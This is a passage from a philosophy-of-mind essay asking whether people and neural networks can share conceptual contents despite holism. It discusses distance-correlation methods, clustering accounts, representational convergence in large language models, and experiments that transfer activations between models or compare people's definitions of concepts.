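If we ignore the third axis, the distance between the concepts is 0. If we fill Ada's gap with a 0, the distance is 0.4. If we leave the gap, the distance is undefined. We can't use geometry to choose among these options, because the choice depends on whether a belief about Guadalajara should affect a person's concept of Nebraska. This is the old problem of holism restated in geometric terms, and it also arises when we decide how much weight each axis should have.

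Comparing only the axes that two people share can make different concepts look the same. Ada and Bruno might agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, while Bruno also thinks that rocks are livelier than turtles and as abstract as numbers. It would be odd to conclude that they have the same concept of a rock.

Churchland believed that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell had solved the problem by finding a way to compare networks with different numbers of units. Fodor and Lepore object that the axes in such a comparison are neurons, but Ada lacks a belief about Guadalajara. Two brains of different sizes might be in similar states that don't have similar meanings. A pattern of activity that makes an animal flee might not do so in a larger brain, where the same neurons have extra connections. So Churchland needs a further argument to get from similar neural states to similar contents. A causal-role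 theorist could try to supply one by showing that the states also have similar causes and effects.

### Axes that don't mean anything

Some of these objections lose their force when a network learns its own space. Grindrod and colleagues discuss Word2vec, a 2013 method that trains a small network to predict missing words. It might give each word a vector of 300 numbers, none of which stands for a feature such as redness or nose width. Rotating the space changes these numbers but keeps every distance between words the same. Grindrod and colleagues therefore locate a word's meaning in its relations to other words, especially its nearest neighbours, and not in its coordinates. The number of axes is then a practical choice that engineers can make by testing how well the model performs.

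To see how stable these relations are, they first built a simple model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words. They then added a short story by Ernest Hemingway with fewer than 1,500. All the similarity scores they list for "know" changed, but only slightly. Its cosine with "understand", for example, went from 0.95231 to 0.95284. Its nine nearest neighbours stayed in the same order. The word "glass", which is rare in the novel, changed much more. Its nearest neighbours were "chandeliers" and "prisms" before they added Hemingway's story, which is set in a café, and "saucer" and "waiter" afterwards.

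The pattern was similar in a larger Word2vec model. Adding 21 million words from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to 143 million from Wikipedia barely changed the neighbours of "can" but noticeably changed those of "atomism", which had appeared only nine times in the Wikipedia articles. So a system in which every word's position depends on the others can still be fairly stable.

If the axes have no meanings, nobody has to choose meaningful ones or explain where their meanings come from. Lists of neighbours also let us compare spaces with different numbers of axes. But to compare two lists, we have to know which items on them correspond. In these models we can match them by spelling, because "understand" is the same string in both. Ada's and Bruno's brain states have no spellings, so we would first need another way to match them.

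Nearby words don't always have similar meanings either. In Stein's novel, the second-nearest word to "know" was "it". In both larger models, the second-nearest word to "can" was "must", but people who learn that they can leave may act differently than if they learned that they must. Learned spaces therefore don't meet the objection about action. They also don't supply truth conditions, and because the models start with words, they need another procedure to represent whole sentences. Learned spaces help most with translation, because researchers can align two spaces and match words by position. William Hamilton and colleagues aligned spaces from different periods and checked the result against known changes, such as the shift of "awful" from "awe-inspiring" to "terrible".

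Grindrod and colleagues focus mainly on communication, which they suggest may succeed by degrees. In their example, a guest says he likes peas, and the cook serves marrowfat peas, which he doesn't like. Nobody notices until dinner that the two understood the word differently. This account of communication is plausible, but the example also supports Fodor and Lepore on action, because the small difference in understanding determines whether the guest eats the peas.

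### Laws that tolerate differences

Senor (1992) proposes three ways psychology might work without people sharing exactly the same contents, in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, a reply to an earlier book by Fodor.

A law could apply to everyone who has any of a group of similar beliefs. Suppose two baseball fans think that the same shortstop should start in the All-Star game, but only one of them thinks it matters that he usually plays on natural grass. If their beliefs differ in content, Fodor would ask which fan really believes that he should start. Senor replies that the law can cover both beliefs without treating either as the real one. The boundaries of such a group will be vague, but so are our ordinary judgements about whether people share a belief. For example, it isn't clear whether a two-year-old who says that Mommy is going to have a baby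 believes the same thing as her ten-year-old sister. Senor still needs a reason to include some beliefs in the group and exclude others, so he still has to say in which respects the beliefs must be similar.

Laws can also use variables. The principle about wanting P and believing that P requires Q applies to both Ada's diamond and Bruno's lunch, without requiring her P to resemble his. Senor gives examples from experimental psychology, such as the finding that people often keep a theory, whatever the theory is, after learning that the evidence for it was false. Using variables is the best reply to the objection about action, because it requires sameness only within each person, where the diamond example shows we need it.

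A strict holist can't use this reply as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) points out that if all of a person's beliefs affect what she means, every new conclusion changes the meanings of the terms she used to reach it. When Ada concludes that she must go to the jeweller's, her concept of a diamond changes slightly. Something has to stay the same while she reasons, such as the symbol or what it refers to.

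Some laws do mention particular things. People who eat peanuts tend to want more peanuts, but this isn't true of every food, and Senor gives Brussels sprouts as one counterexample. He suggests that such laws are about what would satisfy the desire, however the person thinks of it. Someone who thinks peanuts are full of cholesterol and someone who thinks of them as elephant food can both want more of them. But his suggestion works only if their desires are about the same thing.

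### Keeping reference

Two-factor theories hold that a belief's content depends partly on what it refers to, which people can share exactly, and partly on its causal role, which may be merely similar. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people can disagree about whether pork chops are better in Memphis than in Portland, even if they associate very different things with pork chops. The claim has the same truth conditions for both people, so they can't both be right.

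Reference therefore meets the objection about truth. It also meets most of the objection about composition, because "brown dog" applies to exactly those things that "brown" and "dog" both apply to. Roles are harder to combine. If something is a pet fish, we can infer that it probably weighs less than three ounces, but this doesn't follow from its being a pet or from its being a fish. Ned Block replies that a holist can count "if it's a fish, it weighs less than three ounces" as part of the role of "pet", which makes composition possible, though not simple. Shared reference also explains why the sentences about the mouton are translated correctly. It doesn't by itself meet the objection about action, since Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta and not his mother. To meet that objection, we must also require that the same symbol occur in a person's belief and desire.

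Shared reference also helps answer Fodor's (1998) argument that similarity of content presupposes sameness. Pollon (2007), in *The Measure Of Meaning*, illustrates the argument with George Washington. You and I might have similar concepts of him because we both believe that he was the first president and that he cut down a cherry tree, although only one of us believes that he had wooden dentures. But if we share the first two beliefs, we must already share concepts such as PRESIDENT and TREE. A two-factor theorist can answer that our beliefs match because they refer to the same things. We can then count the matching beliefs without assuming that their roles are identical.

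Pollon instead reverses the argument. Fodor appealed to Leibniz's law, by which things are identical if they share all their properties. But the law doesn't determine when two tokens, such as your concept and mine, belong to the same type. Perhaps we can judge that only by how similar they are. This is a fair challenge to Fodor, but it leaves open which similarities count.

Two-factor theories face the problem of explaining what holds the two factors together. Fodor and Lepore have asked why something couldn't have the causal role of "water" but refer to the number four. Another difficulty is that two people can refer to the same thing but share almost no beliefs about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who grew up in Omaha and someone who has never visited. One remedy is to judge the similarity of two people's concepts only by the beliefs that matter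 in the situation. If you are offering someone sugar for her coffee, it matters whether you both think sugar is sweet, but not whether you agree about where it comes from.

The reply from reference is harder to apply to a language model trained only on text. We can usually assume that people use "Nebraska" to refer to Nebraska. On Fodor's theory, the corresponding vector in a model may mean the word rather than the place. If so, two models could have very similar vectors for "Nebraska", with similar effects on everything they write, and still not share a belief about the place.

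## Do separately trained networks, or different people, share contents?

Whether two thinkers share a content depends partly on what content is, but researchers can test the different predictions of rival views. If a state's content depends on its position among other states, researchers can train two networks separately and check whether the positions match. If it depends on causal role, they can move a state from one network into the other and check whether it has the same effects. Reference is harder to test by comparing the networks' internal states. Two identical networks trained on identical texts about two different lakes named Lake Erie would match in every internal comparison, but on Fodor's theory they would represent different lakes.

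### Comparing distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, set out to answer Fodor and Lepore's question of how anyone could compare concepts in two spaces with different axes. Their solution is to ignore the axes and compare distances:

1. Give both networks the same inputs and record the hidden layer's activation vector for each input.
2. Within each network, measure the distance between every pair of vectors.
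3. Correlate the two lists of distances.

Suppose network A has two hidden units and network B has three, with these made-up activations:

```
             network A       network B
red         (0.2, 0.1)    (0.3, 0.1, 0.1)
purple      (0.5, 0.1)    (0.1, 0.2, 0.3)
green       (0.5, 0.5)    (0.5, 0.4, 0.7)
```

A's vector for red has two numbers and B's has three, so we can't measure the distance between them. But we can measure the distances between colors within each network and compare A's distances with B's. In B, for example, red and purple are √(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.3 apart.

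```
                   A       B
red to purple     0.3     0.3
purple to green   0.4     0.6
red to green      0.5     0.7
```

The correlation between the two columns is 0.96. It would stay the same if we rotated either space or doubled every number in it.

Three distances are too few to mean much. Laakso and Cottrell used 627 colour samples, which give 196,251 pairwise distances. They trained small networks to classify each sample as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. They presented the samples in four formats, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three of the formats encoded measurements of light at 12 wavelengths, as decimals, as binary digits or as bumps of activity across several units. The fourth gave only the digits of the sample's serial number, which the networks could learn from because the samples were numbered in order of colour.

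In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same input format, above 0.8 between those with different light-based formats, and somewhat lower with the serial-number networks. The agreement between the light-based formats is less impressive because their inputs were already similar. The distances between inputs had a correlation of nearly 1 for decimals and bumps, and about 0.6 for binary digits and either of the others.

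The second experiment varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Among networks with three to ten, the average correlation was 0.934 for each of the two input formats. These networks had not simply copied their inputs, since their hidden-layer distances correlated with input distances at an average of only 0.23 for light measurements and 0.33 for serial numbers. But the correlation between networks trained on light and networks trained on serial numbers was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this was mostly because they trained the networks for less time. Whatever the reason, a network's size mattered much less than the input it received. This is more encouraging for comparing Ada with Bruno, whose eyes are similar to hers, than for comparing her with a model that has only read text.

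### What the distances leave out

Fodor and Lepore had this method in mind when they objected that similar neural states needn't have similar contents. They compared asking how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states to asking how a vacuum tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers, and neither question is specifically about meaning.

Some of their argument is aimed at Churchland's account of the method, which fits a smaller space inside a larger one. Laakso and Cottrell don't need to do this, since they compare only lists of distances. But the main objection still applies to them, because they assume that points in two networks represent the same thing if they have the same distances to other points. Their experiments show that networks can come close to meeting this condition, but not that meeting it is enough for shared content.

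A high correlation between two networks' distances isn't even enough for a shared causal role. Suppose we change network B's output weights so that its vector for purple produces the answer "green" and its vector for green produces "purple". The hidden vectors haven't changed, so the correlation with A is still 0.96, but B now gets both colours wrong. Networks can also share a causal role when the correlation is low. In a third network, red and purple might be 0.5 apart, purple and green 0.4, and red and green 0.3. Its correlation with A would be −1, but with suitable output weights it could classify every colour correctly.

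Distance between vectors is a better guide to causal role within one network than between two. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, points out that the next layer applies the same weights to every vector, so nearby vectors give the next step of processing similar starting points. Two networks have different weights, so vectors in similar positions needn't have similar effects.

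In *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003), Calvo Garzón argued that the method doesn't solve the problem of background information. People with different histories know different things about the same subject, whereas Laakso and Cottrell's networks all learned about colour from the same samples. According to Shea, Calvo Garzón's point is that networks trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, would almost certainly arrange them differently. The order doesn't seem to matter much, because Laakso and Cottrell shuffled the samples throughout their second experiment and still got correlations above 0.9 within each format. Different samples are a more serious problem, which one could test by training one network mostly on reds and another mostly on blues, then comparing them on samples both had learned.

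### Clusters instead of positions

After training, a network's activation vectors often fall into clusters. Shea proposes that these clusters are the vehicles of content. On the stronger of two versions he considers, all the vectors in a cluster are tokens of one type, and small differences between them can usually be ignored.

Shea attributes content to clusters because they help to explain how networks deal with new inputs. When a trained network correctly classifies a new sample, the sample's vector often falls into an existing cluster. To explain why this leads to the right answer, we have to mention something the new sample shares with the old ones. For Shea, a cluster represents the property that its samples share, that distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters, and that is relevant to the network's task. For example, NETtalk, a network that learned to convert written English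 into speech sounds, separated vowels from consonants in its hidden layer, although its task was only to identify individual sounds. If a consonant produced a vector in the vowel cluster, the network would be misrepresenting it as a vowel.

Shea also retells an unpublished story about a network that was supposed to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on the original photographs but failed on new ones. The photographers had taken all the tank pictures in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to detect the difference in light. Another network might have given the same answers on the original photographs by detecting tanks. Agreement on the training examples therefore doesn't show that two networks share a content.

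On this view, two networks share a content if each has a cluster for the same property, wherever the clusters lie. The network whose correlation with A was −1 could share all three of A's colour contents. Shea therefore treats a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test as strong evidence of shared content between networks that form clusters and learn the same task from the same samples. He doesn't think networks need a high score to share content. The view also helps with Calvo Garzón's objection, because different background information could move a cluster without changing what it represents.

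Shea's account addresses what hidden clusters refer to, which a comparison of distances does not. But the clusters' contents depend on the contents of the outputs, which mean whatever the engineers intend. Two colour networks share the content *red* partly because the same people decided what their outputs stood for. Shea suggests that evolved purposes could replace the engineers' intentions in animals. He also accepts that his account doesn't extend to conceptual thought. A cluster can represent that the present sample is red, but it has no separate parts for the sample and the colour, so the account offers little help with a belief such as that Paris is north of Lyon.

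### Do large models converge?

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed a similar way to compare computer models with brains without matching individual model units to recording sites. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that using this method can lead researchers to the wrong conclusions about mechanism, which fits the example of network B and its altered output weights.

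How similar two networks appear also depends on the measure used. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared the middle layers of two small language models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, first with their trained weights and then with random ones. Centred kernel alignment, a common measure, gave a similarity of about 0.01 for the trained models and about 0.8 for the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this result to a few very large numbers in the trained models' vectors, which outweigh the rest. Another measure, based only on whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both models, gave 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. A similarity score is therefore hard to interpret without an untrained model for comparison.

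In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models get larger and learn from more varied data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, whatever their architecture and whether they learn from text or images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it is true, the representations of separately trained models would have similar geometry because the models are modelling the same world.

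Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that representations of text, images, sounds and brain activity have a common structure. They find the evidence persuasive overall, but they reject the idea that this structure reveals a fundamental level of reality. The structure could come from the methods used to produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from the fact that all the data come from human life on Earth. The first would make the similarity uninteresting. The other two would not prevent Ada, Bruno and a language model from sharing contents, because their representations would still be similar.

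The degree of similarity varies greatly. In one experiment that Ramidi and Scharp describe, researchers compared two sets of word vectors with recordings of brain activity from people listening to stories. The average correlations were only 0.057 and 0.086.

Cárdenas Piepereit also found signs that models often group words by topic rather than by meaning. The test checked whether the members of each of 12 pairs of related concepts and 12 pairs of near-synonyms were closer together than chance would predict. Related pairs were closer at every layer tested in two of the four models, but synonyms were in only one, Mistral-7B. If a model places "doctor" near "hospital" but not reliably near "physician", its geometry is better evidence of which words occur together than of which beliefs are the same.

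The three models that process text only from left to right had higher CKA similarity to one another than to FLAN-T5, whose encoder uses the words on both sides. This is weak evidence against the claim that architecture makes little difference, because the nearest-neighbour measure showed no clear divide and CKA had already given misleading results for these models.

### Matching without a dictionary

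To compare distances, researchers have to know which state in one system corresponds to which in the other. Laakso and Cottrell knew this because they gave both networks the same samples. When the correspondence is unknown, researchers can try every possible pairing and keep the one that makes the distances match best.

Suppose we lose the labels for network B's three vectors. There are six ways to pair them with A's. The correct pairing gives a correlation of 0.96 and the next best gives 0.72, so we can recover the labels from the distances alone.

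Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched categories in a vision model with categories in a language model. With ten categories, they checked all 3,628,800 ways to pair them and matched up to 100% of the categories correctly. They also used a faster search to build an image classifier without any matched pairs of words and images. It was right 51.1% of the time on a standard set of images, compared with 10% for guessing.

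Knowing even a few pairs helps a lot. In another study that Ramidi and Scharp review, Aho and colleagues simulated a child learning words. On each trial, the learner had to match two new words with two new images, using their similarities to words and images it had already paired. It was right about 80% of the time when it knew 21 pairs and about 90% when it knew 83.

These results are more relevant to reference than the colour experiments because they suggest that the vectors a model learns from text contain information about which words go with which things. A text-only model's vector for "cat" might therefore have a connection with cats beyond the word. But the researchers did the matching, and the language model may not use it. A pattern of distances can also fit more than one set of things. If red, purple and green were all equally far apart in both networks, all six ways of pairing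 the colours across the networks would fit equally well.

### The same story in three languages

A model that knows several languages could keep separate representations for each, or use the same ones for the French "chat" and the English "cat". Jiahai Feng and colleagues decoded who had which job from a model's representations of short texts, and their method still worked when they translated the texts into Spanish. This suggests that the model shares representations between languages.

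Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, looked for something similar in people. They analysed brain scans of 227 people, 112 of whom had followed *The Little Prince* in Chinese, English or French. They chose 24 evenly spaced sentences from each of nine parts of the story and measured how much each person's brain responses differed from one sentence to another. They compared these differences with the average for speakers of another language. The patterns of differences were similar for all three pairs of languages, and more so in brain areas that combine information than in those that mainly handle sensation and movement.

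They also trained a decoder on the brain scans of one language group and used it to produce text from the scans of another. The decoder converted brain activity into the activation vectors of BLOOM-1.1B, a language model that covers 46 languages. In all six combinations, the decoded text was closer to the original than text the model generated without any brain data. This is indirect evidence that BLOOM also represents sentences and their translations in similar ways, because the result would otherwise be hard to explain.

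None of this shows that the participants had the same beliefs. Someone can understand a sentence about a little prince living on a tiny planet without believing it. The similarities are also fairly coarse, since they concern how moments in a story differ from one another rather than exactly what each sentence claims.

### Moving a state from one model to another

The most direct way to test whether two models' states share a causal role is to put one model's state into the other. Cárdenas Piepereit reported an experiment of this kind in August 2026:

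1. Give the first model a question and record an activation vector from a middle layer.
2. Use a small network, trained on other questions, to convert this vector into one that the second model can use.
3. Give the second model only the prompt "Answer:" and replace its vector at the end of the prompt with the converted one.
4. Let the second model write up to 25 pieces of text, and check which of 20 questions its own representation of that text is closest to.

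The conversion worked fairly well in three pairs of models, where the converted vector was closest to the second model's own vector for the right question 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. When FLAN-T5 was the second model, the result was no better than chance, so Cárdenas Piepereit left that model out of the full test.

The full test used ten questions with three attempts at each. When a state moved from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, the text was closest to the right question in 7 of 30 attempts, or 23.3%, though this rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 10% to 40%). This never happened when the inserted state came from a different question. The two pairs where Mistral-7B received the state had no successes, even though the conversion had worked just as well. Similar geometry therefore didn't guarantee similar effects. The failures might have had practical causes, such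 as inserting the state at the wrong layer, so they don't show that Mistral lacks a state with the right role.

Even when the transfer worked, Phi-3 usually didn't answer the question. The state for "What is the square of 9?" led it to write about the area of a triangle, and the state for a question about how many wheels a bicycle has led it to write about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the vehicle was transferred but not the content.

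That seems backwards, because the vehicle in Qwen was one list of numbers and the vehicle in Phi-3 was a different list that the converting network had calculated from it. The conversion preserved something more like a rough topic, such as counting the parts of something. The two states therefore seem to share a little of their causal role, and perhaps some coarse content, but not a vehicle. They also aren't good candidates for a shared belief, because the first model had only read a question. A better test would be to transfer a state in which the first model has accepted some information, such as that a shop closes at six, and see whether the second model uses that information in its plans.

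### What 125 people mean by "plant"

Researchers can't move an activation vector from one person's head to another's, but they can compare what people write. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) asked 125 people to define nine concepts in their own words, using 100 to 150 characters for each: plant, flower, rose, clothing, jacket, blazer, game, board game and chess. They turned each definition into a vector with a language model that places sentences with similar meanings close together. For each concept, they then compared the vectors of every pair of people.

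The measure of sharedness is the average of (1 + cosine)/2, so it would be 1 if all the vectors were identical. It ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". Even a definition of "rose" and a definition of "jacket" would score 0.665 on this scale. Two people's definitions of "plant" had an average cosine of about 0.57, slightly lower than the 0.596 between definitions of "rose" and definitions of "flower". So there is no particular cosine above which two people have the same concept.

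The researchers also measured how much of the variation between pairs came from particular people. It was between 65% and 73%, depending on the concept, so some people's definitions were unusually far from everybody else's. Durstewitz and Buehler take this as evidence that people have stable personal understandings of concepts. But each person defined each concept only once, and a clumsy or hurried definition would also be far from the others. Asking people to define the same concepts again a month later would help separate the two explanations.

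A second task tested whether the definitions also predicted people's choices. For each concept, participants chose which of two descriptions better matched their understanding of it. For "plant", one choice was between a tall oak in a wild forest and a small orchid in a pot. The researchers predicted that people would choose the description whose vector was closer to that of their own definition. This was correct 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When a question was repeated, people gave the same answer 89.3% of the time. Predictions based on another participant's definition were correct 60.6% of the time, so most of what the definitions predicted was common to the group, and only 2.4 percentage points depended on whose definition was used.

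This second task connects how people describe a concept with a judgement they make using it, so it is evidence about a small part of the concept's causal role. It provides little evidence about reference. Durstewitz and Buehler distinguish a concept from a person's private understanding of it, which can be incomplete or mistaken. Someone who thinks first of oaks and someone who thinks first of orchids can both have beliefs about plants.

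The distance between two definitions' vectors also doesn't show how much their difference matters. Ada's and Bruno's definitions of a capital could easily have similar vectors, since both are about cities and countries, but Ada and Bruno would disagree about the capital of France if its government moved to Lyon.
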